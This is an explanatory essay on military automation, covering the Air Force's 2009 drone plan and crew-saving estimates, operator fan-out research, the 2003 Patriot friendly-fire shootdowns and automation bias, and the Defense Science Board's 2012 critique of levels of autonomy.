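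The Air Force would not let machines decide to kill until political and military leaders had settled whether machines should have this power at all, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would be responsible for mistakes. The planners wanted this debate to happen soon so that its results could guide the engineers. They worried in particular about nuclear strike, where the guidance technology might be ready before the safeguards. If leaders did give permission, commanders would set the level of autonomy for each mission, or each phase of one, much as they set rules of engagement for people. The aircraft would have to earn trust "approaching that of humans charged with executing missions", which is another human standard, though a vaguer one than instructions per second.

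The planners conceded that no communications link is completely reliable. They wanted crewed aircraft to remain able to hit important targets in case the links failed or leaders lacked the political will to use autonomous strikes.

The condition applied only to lethal decisions, so it did not prevent the near-term savings the Air Force expected.

### What the planners expected to save

Colonel Eric Mathewson, who ran the task force behind the plan, estimated the savings in a briefing, *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). His first case had 50 Reaper patrols with ten pilots each, plus 70 pilots for the seven aircraft that would always be in transit. In the second, multi-aircraft control let one station run two patrols and one aircraft in transit. In the third, software flew half of the patrols, and only a few pilots monitored them.

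| | Pilots on patrol | Pilots for transit or monitoring | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft per pilot | 500 | 70 | 570 | |
| Multi-aircraft control, planned for 2012 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 56% |
| The same, with half the patrols automated | 125 | 25 | 150 | 74% |

The slide gives the last saving as 64 percent, but Mathewson's own totals make it 74.

He compared this with a container port that had gone from four operators for each crane to one operator for six cranes, a 24-fold gain. The comparison is too favorable to the aircraft, because a port's computer has a record of where every container is, while the aircraft have to search for targets that may be hiding.

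The table also counts only pilots. The plan's list of the people needed for all the Air Force's unmanned aircraft adds up to about 15,500, including roughly 1,650 pilots, 5,500 people for maintenance and 5,300 to process and analyze intelligence. Multi-aircraft control did not reduce the number of people needed for maintenance or intelligence. It also did not reduce the number of sensor operators, because each of the four aircraft kept its own. The planners knew this and asked the laboratories to work on automated analysis.

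### How many aircraft one person can handle

Mathewson's figures depend on a pilot's being able to run several aircraft well, and engineers have a simple formula for that. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the idea of fan-out in the early 2000s. Suppose that a vehicle can be left alone for a time NT before its performance drops too far, and that the operator then needs a time IT to put it right. While the first vehicle looks after itself, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, one after another. Counting the first vehicle as well gives

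fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a vehicle can fly alone for 9 minutes and each intervention takes 3 minutes, the operator has time for three other vehicles, and the fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. The operator then has no spare time, because four 3-minute interventions fill the whole 12-minute cycle.

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle at exactly the right moment and already knows what it has been doing. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Paul Mitchell dropped that assumption in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, because the operator needs time to work out what is going on, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time, WT, to the time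 for each intervention:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

With 3 minutes of waiting, the same example gives 9/(3 + 3) + 1 = 2.5, so the operator can manage two vehicles rather than four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulator in which people supervised several unmanned aircraft with targets to strike on a schedule. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft per person by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from people failing to notice that an aircraft needed their attention. In one version, the software carried out its plan unless the operator objected. That should have removed most of the queueing, but the prediction still fell by 36 percent.

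The limit is much higher when the machines need less supervision. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles, which flew themselves, to new targets in flight. People coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but with 16 their performance and their grasp of the situation were clearly worse. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. By that rule, even without any waiting, the operator in the example should have 2.8 vehicles instead of four.

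Giving operators less to do causes problems too. In a later experiment by Cummings and colleagues, volunteers supervised highly automated vehicles for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Some of the best performers were also often distracted, but they checked back regularly, and it may be possible to train people to do this.

The fan-out for a Predator or Reaper depends on the phase of the flight. If an aircraft in transit can fly for an hour without attention and a check takes 3 minutes, the first formula gives a fan-out of 21. During an attack the pilot must attend to the aircraft constantly, so NT is close to zero and the fan-out is one. Crew planning is difficult because a quiet patrol can become an attack within minutes. If one pilot has two patrols and both find a target, someone else must take over one of them, so the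 Air Force has to keep that person on shift. The savings from multi-aircraft control shrink as this happens more often.

### What became of multi-aircraft control

By 2009, crews had already flown thousands of combat hours using the technique, according to the U.S. Air Force. The planners wanted to equip the last seven to ten ground stations on the production line for it, if they could get the money.

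Five years later the Air Force replaced the whole plan with *RPA Vector* (2014), which again treats multi-aircraft control as a technology to develop. Even its use in transit, the easy case, had to wait for a new workstation. *RPA Vector* states that use of the method would depend on the mission and the environment, and that cooperating aircraft would need more autonomy than anyone had yet fielded. The Air Force had dropped Foxhunt, one of its research projects on cooperating aircraft, in 2013. The assumption about money had also failed. *RPA Vector* describes the planners' task as balancing the ambitions of 2009 against "the reality of constrained resources".

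Mathewson's 250 pilots for 2012 never became the norm. The idea may still work, since a single crew from Air Force Special Operations Command controlled three Reapers at once in a demonstration in late 2023. But for well over a decade the Air Force has not moved from demonstrating the idea to staffing for it, and the fan-out experiments suggest a reason. In those years, crews followed cars, talked to troops under fire and prepared to shoot, and few of their missions stayed benign from start to finish.

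### The shortage of crews

Meanwhile the demand for patrols kept growing. By GAO's count, the Air Force flew 33 at a time in 2008 and 60 in 2015. David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, and the scholar Isaac Flanagan argued in 2026 that trained people and organisation, not the number of aircraft, had limited these operations. Defense One quotes their figure of nearly 150 people for each Predator patrol. Others have given 170, probably because they counted different roles as part of the team. The 2009 savings look small against either figure, since Mathewson's most ambitious case would have removed about eight pilots per patrol.

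The Air Force also underestimated how many pilots it needed. In 2008 it set a crew ratio, the number of pilots for each patrol, without counting all the tasks that some units performed. GAO's *Air Force*, an audit of April 2014, found that officials thought the ratio was too low but that the service had not updated it. Air Force guidance warned that low crew ratios "diminish combat capability and cause flight safety to suffer", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: RPA Operations Undermanned, Overstressed*.

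The Air Force gained pilots, but the number of posts grew about as fast. In August 2015 it had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded posts on Predators and Reapers, a gap of 22 percent. In September 2019 it had 1,320 for 1,652 posts, a gap of 20 percent. The gap for sensor operators, whom multi-aircraft control would not have replaced, grew from under 10 percent in fiscal year 2016 to 28 percent by September 2019, when there were 919 people for 1,277 posts.

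The shortage of crews made it harder to train new ones. To meet surges in demand, the Air Force had taken people and equipment away from training, as its planners admitted in 2014. At Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, home of the largest Reaper school, GAO found 110 pilot instructors for 147 posts in September 2019, and 82 sensor-operator instructors for 141. Even the number of posts was too low, because the Air Force had calculated it in 2009 for a course of 49 training days, and the course had since grown to 83. With too few instructors, the school trained too few crews, so the front-line squadrons had nobody to spare as instructors. The instructors who remained had more work and more reason to leave. In June 2019 the responsible commander suspended about 15 percent of the training to get students through the course.

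Working conditions made it harder to keep people. The squadrons had been fighting without a real break since 2007, and because they fought from bases at home, the usual rules on rest after a deployment did not apply. Crews worked around the clock in shifts that changed every five to eight weeks, and the schedule wore them out. Specialists at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told GAO that three or four months on one shift would be better for sleep. The Air Force had adopted a proposal to change shifts every four to six months and marked it "complete", but the squadrons GAO visited were still on the old pattern. Yet in 12 of 14 focus groups, crews said that contributing to the fighting every day was a good side of the job.

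More autonomy could have eased some of the strain on crews, especially the hours spent watching aircraft in transit. But planners in 2009 already saw spare crews as a possible source of extra missions. If commanders want more patrols whenever crews become available, labour-saving software will increase surveillance and leave crews about as tired as before.

### Landing by hand

Landing is a narrower task than running a patrol, and the US Air Force and Army handled it differently. Air Force pilots landed Predators and Reapers by hand, using a nose camera that gave them little view to either side, and they could not feel the aircraft move. The Army preferred automatic landing, first for the small Shadow and later for the Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator that enlisted soldiers operate.

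The Predator's early safety record was poor. From 1999 to 2004 it had 19 Class A accidents, the most serious category, in about 96,000 flying hours, according to the U.S. Air Force (2005). That is roughly 20 per 100,000 hours. The service reported an average of 24 because it averaged the yearly rates, which gives too much weight to early years with little flying. By either figure, the rate was around ten times that of crewed Air Force aircraft. It was falling, and the Air Force expected automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper to reduce it further.

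These figures do not show how many accidents happened on landing. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), by Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration, found that human factors played a part in about two thirds of the Predator accidents but only about a fifth of those of the Army's Shadow. It is fairer to compare the Shadow with another Army aircraft, the Hunter, which a pilot beside the runway landed by remote control. Human factors contributed to nearly half of the Hunter's accidents, and most of those happened during take-off or landing. The numbers are small, the aircraft differ in many ways, and a low share of human error can just mean that an aircraft breaks down a lot. Still, the Army operated both the Hunter and the Shadow, and Shadow crews had little chance to make the kind of mistake that was common with the Hunter.

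Automation did not prevent other mistakes. In one accident that Williams describes, a Shadow's landing went wrong and the crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged aircraft never received it. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow in the air. Nobody had cancelled the command, so the second Shadow's engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. A station that handles several aircraft at once creates more opportunities for such errors.

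In 2009 the Air Force hoped to demonstrate an automatic Reaper landing within a year and to field a limited system in 2011. An Air Force crew at Creech first landed a Reaper automatically in 2018. The planners had asked in 2009 to speed up the system's development, and they blamed earlier delays on conflicts between programmes and on the manufacturer's limited capacity to develop it. The later delay is therefore weak evidence that pilots resisted a machine that could do their job.

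### Why "unmanned" became "remotely piloted"

The Air Force changed its vocabulary over the same years. In 2005 it used "remotely piloted aircraft" (RPA) alongside "unmanned aerial vehicle" and called for common definitions. The 2009 plan has "unmanned" in its title, which its 2014 successor replaced with "RPA".

The Air Force had good reasons to replace "unmanned" with "remotely piloted." Its leaders complained that "unmanned" was misleading because the aircraft needed well over a hundred people. Members of Congress who believe that a system has no crew may see little reason to fund one. The word "pilot" also matters in air law. In clear weather, American rules make the pilot ultimately responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, so a service that wants to fly Reapers among airliners benefits from reminding regulators that each Reaper has a pilot. And when a missile kills the wrong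 person, "remotely piloted" at least directs attention to the person at the controls.

Critics also suspected that the pilots who ran the Air Force were protecting their profession. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said in 2008 that getting more surveillance aircraft into the wars had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. Michael Isherwood, a retired fighter pilot, thought the greatest challenge might be changing a culture that did not accept unmanned aircraft as equals. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), he passed on a story about Air Force Academy cadets who were excited about flying the F-22 or F-35 but resigned to flying unmanned aircraft.

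The official definition gives the critics some support. In 2014 the U.S. Air Force reserved "remotely piloted aircraft" for its larger machines and required each to have a rated pilot, meaning someone with a formal aviation qualification and in practice an officer. It still called smaller aircraft, such as the hand-launched Raven, "unmanned". Their operators are not rated pilots, although the Air Force holds them responsible for the flight in the same way. A person controls both the Raven and the Reaper, so the difference in name has a lot to do with the operator's status. The Army uses enlisted soldiers to operate the Gray Eagle, which suggests that the work does not require an officer.

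Other evidence suggests that the Air Force was not set on protecting its pilots' jobs. It published a plan to cut the number of pilots needed for 50 patrols from 570 to 150. Automation would also have released pilots whom the Air Force had moved to Predator squadrons from fighters such as the F-16, many of whom wanted to go back. In September 2009 the first eight pilots without any traditional flight training graduated at Creech, and in 2010 the service created a separate career for such pilots. By December 2019 they made up 64 percent of its pilots of unmanned aircraft. The planners also considered requiring sensor operators to qualify as aircrew and decided that this was unnecessary.

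The charge is therefore more convincing about rank and titles than about automation. Even on rank, the Air Force has partly relented. After Congress passed a law on the subject in 2016, the Air Force began to let enlisted airmen fly the unarmed Global Hawk, though it kept officers as pilots of the armed Reaper.

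## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of supervision

The Air Force plan of 2009 would have turned pilots into supervisors. Some soldiers had been doing that job since 1984, when the US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has a crew in a control station near the radar and launchers, so it is not an unmanned system, but its software does much of what drone planners wanted software to do. It finds and classifies objects and can start an attack, while the crew watch and step in when needed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

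John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve firing, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies suggested that the software was too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) to use automatically against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it that way. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to control each step, and the Army was confident in the mode after the war.

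### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes how the Patriot crew shot the aircraft down.

The Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the screen showed the Patriot crew such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing the Tornado's pilot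 and navigator.

The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded the codes for one IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had limited information about the air traffic around them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

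The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the aircraft's failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is compatible with the British findings, but it does not explain why a single IFF failure was enough to get an aircraft shot down.

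The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) counts three independent safeguards that failed together: the software's identification of the target, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and the human in the loop. But the safeguards were not fully independent, because the computer used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria, and a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the classification. The crew then had little information except the computer's symbol and the same missing reply, so a single fault in the Tornado weakened all three safeguards.

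### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby. The software could still track targets automatically, but it could not fire until a person brought a launcher to "ready". Pilots were nervous too. Soon after the Tornado was shot down, a radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and destroyed it without killing anyone.

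On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, a step that commanders had added as a check. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

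Investigators have not agreed on what the radars detected. In Central Command's version, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre mistook the jet for a missile, and each site's report made the others more confident. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. In this account, the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby.

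*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. This may partly reconcile the two versions, since the jet that was shot down could have been the source of the false track. In either version, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same error could have affected both batteries.

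An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unjust. In his view, the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### Why most alarms can be false

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance seven years before the board's broader study of autonomy. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The task force rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly objects for every hostile one.

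Suppose that the software recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. That sounds like a good system. In Iraq it would have produced 41 false alarms along with the nine real ones, so the chance that a given alarm was real would be

9 / (9 + 41) = 18 percent.

Now give the same software a war in which the enemy fires 900 missiles and friendly aircraft make 4,100 flights.

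| | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| Hostile missiles | 9 | 900 |
| False alarms, at one flight in 1,000 | 41 | about 4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18% | over 99% |

With the same software, a crew would be right to trust almost every alarm in the second war but not in the first. The software could have misjudged no more than about one flight in 4,600 for even half the alarms in Iraq to be real.

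The error rate in this example is invented, and counting each flight only once understates the software's chances to make an error. There were about 60 Patriot fire units, and several could observe the same aircraft, so the task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With one million observations, one error in 100,000 would still produce ten false targets. Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, a very low rate of about one in 20,000. But it made only 11 engagements in the war, so those two were nearly a fifth of the total.

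The problem of false alarms was worse for anti-radiation missiles. The nine real missiles were all ballistic, and the task force's public summary mentions no anti-radiation missile fired at a battery. If Iraq fired none, every alarm like the one that led to the shootdown of the Tornado was false, however good the software was.

Some crews suspected that many of their targets were false. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter with one battery, described operators wondering whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". The task force concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust them, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war.

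### Trust that nobody had earned

Hawley had warned the Army about this in a working paper in 1992. His laboratory published a version of it in 2005 as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation*. After the Gulf War, the Army had done roughly the opposite of what he advised, cutting both the training and the experience of its crews. The remaining training relied on rote drills, and crews qualified by completing them correctly. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

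Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. Students who watched the gauges unaided caught 97 percent of the important events, while those with a computerised aid caught 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to report them. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, about two thirds of the responses followed the aid.

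Professional training does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore its advice. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent. Unlike the Patriot crews, these doctors had more than a minute to decide and apparently faced no physical danger.

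*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment closer to the Patriot crews' task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to be wary of its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers, but the pattern suggests that a short course might make operators more trusting of AI without teaching them when to doubt it.

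### Attention and lost skill

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments suggest that this is difficult. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

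Reliable machines can be harder to supervise. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulator while software monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about 82 percent of the software's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about a third when its reliability stayed constant. They were busy with other tasks at the time, and did far better when watching the engines was their only job.

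The Patriot crews had difficulty because they had one minute to judge an alarm and had not followed the traffic that would have put it in context. Neither crew missed an alarm, so simple inattention does not explain the shootdowns.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why supervising automation is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to monitor it and take over when the automation fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and automation takes away the practice. They also need time to understand what the process is doing, and Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for it. Since automation usually fails when something is unusual, the person who takes over needs more skill than one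 who had been in control all along. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

There is some recent evidence of skill loss in medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may have changed, but the drop is large for a few months.

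Bainbridge's argument applies to Patriot, but her operators had once run their plants by hand. Many Patriot soldiers in 2003 had never fought an air battle with less automated equipment, so they had no earlier skill to lose. Hawley doubts that simulators can fully make up for this lack of experience, because the extreme situations in which a person must intervene are the hardest to simulate.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the way the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software than on the crews. Soldiers tried it only near the end of development, when changing the design was too expensive. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the fault or included it in training. On this view, even an experienced crew would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That is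 persuasive about the Tornado, though it would probably have survived if the crew had waited a little longer. It is less persuasive about the F/A-18, since a director who knew the launchers' mode could have given a different order. Even so, with a better design, an order to get the launchers ready would not have caused them to fire.

### What slower control would have cost

Patriot also defended against ballistic missiles, as the Army had intended. Its crews engaged all nine of them, and the Defense Science Board task force judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles hurt anyone or did any damage. In 1991, by contrast, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software caused the failure, but a crew that took too long to approve a shot would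 also have let the missile through.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get that permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have caused.

There is a strong case for firing quickly at ballistic missiles, especially when many arrive at once, and Hawley accepts it. The case is weaker for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew were defending themselves against a single supposed missile. Hawley's main technical complaint is that crews had few points at which they could influence the automatic mode. Designers could let crews approve some steps without requiring them to approve every one. Software could also fire quickly at ballistic missiles but require more evidence before firing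 at anything that might be an aircraft. Even this might not have saved White, because the software reported a ballistic missile.

Scharre argues that people were still useful as a fail-safe, since a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept repeating the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles. That is plausible, because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But the people who prevented a repetition were mostly commanders, who changed the rules over the following days. Human supervision worked much better over days than in the minute before a launch.

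### What has changed since

The British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. American forces have since replaced the encrypted IFF mode that performed badly in 2003. The US Army has also begun to field a command system that combines data from many radars, which should leave a battery less isolated than the one in Kuwait.

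The Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions. It now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the computer's classifications. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. In 2017 Hawley, who had worked on Patriot, was less satisfied. He wrote that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not go as scripted.

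Later friendly-fire cases have involved other equipment but some of the same weaknesses. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed a second. Navy investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. Many observers suspected a Patriot battery, but New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* also cites a report blaming a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

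## The Defense Science Board report of 2012 and the turn to human-machine teams

In 2010 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board where it could use autonomy more aggressively. The board's task force, led by Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields, head of the Draper engineering laboratory, answered in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force wanted more autonomy, and complained that the services neglected software that already worked, such as automatic landing, route planning and automatic return to base after a lost link. Yet it told the Pentagon to stop planning by levels of autonomy. It wrote that the true value of unmanned systems is to extend what people can do, "not to provide a direct human replacement". They can, for instance, watch an area without tiring or enter places too dangerous for a soldier.

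By then the services had several scales of autonomy, including the ten-step scale of the early roadmaps and the four-level scale of 2011. The task force traced most such scales to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank had listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At the lower steps the computer only suggests options. In the middle it acts if a person approves or, one step up, unless a person vetoes the action in time. At the top it acts alone and ignores the person. The task force thought that Sheridan had offered a way to describe who is doing what at a given moment, and that planners had mistaken it for a series of stages that machines should advance through.

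This mistake caused practical problems. No single level describes an aircraft whose functions are split between people and software. Engineers who aim for a level build the functions that define it and tend to neglect the displays and tools that let a person understand and correct the machine. The services then need more people to handle unexpected events. The task force also complained that the services, and even groups within one service, had spent time and money on competing definitions.

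The task force also thought that scales of autonomy frightened commanders needlessly by placing a machine entirely on its own at the top. It argued that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people always set the limits. This is only partly reassuring, because a commander can question a soldier afterwards but not a weapon, and a weapon that has lost its communications link still has limits but nobody watching it.

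### One surveillance mission in three views

The task force proposed asking three questions about each design instead of assigning it a level: who uses the autonomy, when in the mission they use it, and what they give up for it. Suppose a Predator has to watch a stretch of road overnight because a supply convoy will pass at dawn and insurgents may try to bury bombs there.

The cognitive echelon view covers the users, from the crew up to the mission commander. The mission timeline divides the job into a beginning, a middle and an end. The table combines the two to show one possible division of the work.

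| | Before the patrol | On patrol | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and sensor operator | Software checks the aircraft and takes off | Software flies the orbit, and the sensor operator examines anything odd | Software flies home and lands |
| Team leader | Software proposes routes, and the leader picks one | The leader decides whether the aircraft may leave the road to follow a suspect | Software sorts the video for the analysts |
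| Mission commander | Software matches aircraft to the night's tasks, and the commander sets priorities | The commander weighs the road against an urgent request from elsewhere | The commander decides whether the convoy goes |

Developers had put most of their effort into the top row, mainly into the routine parts of the flight. At higher levels of command, staffs still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although computers are good at that kind of problem. Rating the aircraft's level of autonomy would hide this, because a Predator that took off, circled and landed by itself would score well even if the commander's staff had taken hours to assign it to the right road.

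The third view consists of five trade-offs, which the task force called trade spaces. The first, fitness, is between the best performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises. Software can calculate the orbit that covers the road most often for the least fuel, but an aircraft with no fuel to spare cannot wait out a dust storm or check a second road. The Predator fleet had a similar problem, because planners had expected about 20 orbits and commanders came to demand 85 around the clock. The task force gave this as the reason a patrol took about 170 people.

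The trade-off under "plans" is between efficiency and thoroughness. Software that looks only for disturbed earth on the road saves computing power, but it will miss men crawling into a culvert underneath. It may also keep watching the road after the convoy has switched to another one. "Impact" concerns where decisions are made. A crew that can follow a suspicious motorcyclist on its own authority will act quickly but leave the road unwatched. Requiring the crew to ask first takes time and people for coordination.

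"Perspectives" refers to the choice between a close view and a wide one, since a camera zoomed in on one man no longer shows the road, and to the large volume of images that results from trying to have both. The Defense Science Board reported that the Predator's growing output had required 30 percent more analysts, and that only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The convoy's own commander might therefore never see the relevant images.

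The last trade-off, responsibility, is between short-term and long-term goals. If software lands the aircraft, people can think about the convoy. The task force estimated that automating take-off and landing could save 30 percent of the cost of operating a Predator. That seems high unless it includes the cost of aircraft that crews wrecked on the runway, since pilots were only about one in twelve of the people needed for a patrol.

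The framework is a good list of questions, but it includes no measurements, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how much fuel to keep in reserve for dust storms. The task force itself had trouble keeping the categories apart. It swapped the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives" in one of its lists, and a busy procurement office would probably have at least as much trouble.

### The substitution myth

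The engineering criticism behind the 2012 report goes back decades. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Designers used such lists to assign each task to whichever did it better. This approach assumed that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work, which later researchers called the "substitution myth".

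Automating one task usually changes the rest of the work, because someone has to set up the machine, check it, notice when it is wrong and take over. In the 1980s Earl Wiener, who studied airline pilots, found that new navigation computers reduced the work in cruise, when pilots had little to do anyway. The computers could add work near the airport, where pilots were busiest, because a change of runway could mean typing in a new route.

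The task force saw the same error in the hope that more autonomy would fix a badly designed vehicle. It described this as the expectation that "a little more technology will be enough, this time", and warned that adding autonomy often created a need for more people. For this it cited a paper co-written by David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University. In 2013 Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson made the argument at greater length in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The article and the board's report draw on the same school of research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

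The seven myths are that (1) autonomy is a single quantity, (2) levels of autonomy are a scientific basis for roadmaps, (3) engineers can bolt on autonomy as a component, (4) "autonomous systems" really are autonomous, (5) full autonomy would end the need for people and machines to collaborate, (6) machines will simply replace people or multiply what people can do, and (7) full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

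Bradshaw and his colleagues answer the first myth by distinguishing what a machine can do without help from what it is free to decide. A Predator that can circle for 20 hours but may not change its route has a lot of ability and little freedom. A machine is dangerous if it has more freedom than its abilities justify, and money is wasted on abilities it isn't free to use. They answer the fifth myth by arguing that greater ability can increase the need for coordination. A drone that can only circle needs little communication with the team. One that can choose which vehicle to follow has to report its choice and the reason for it to the team, or two drones may follow the same truck while another drives away.

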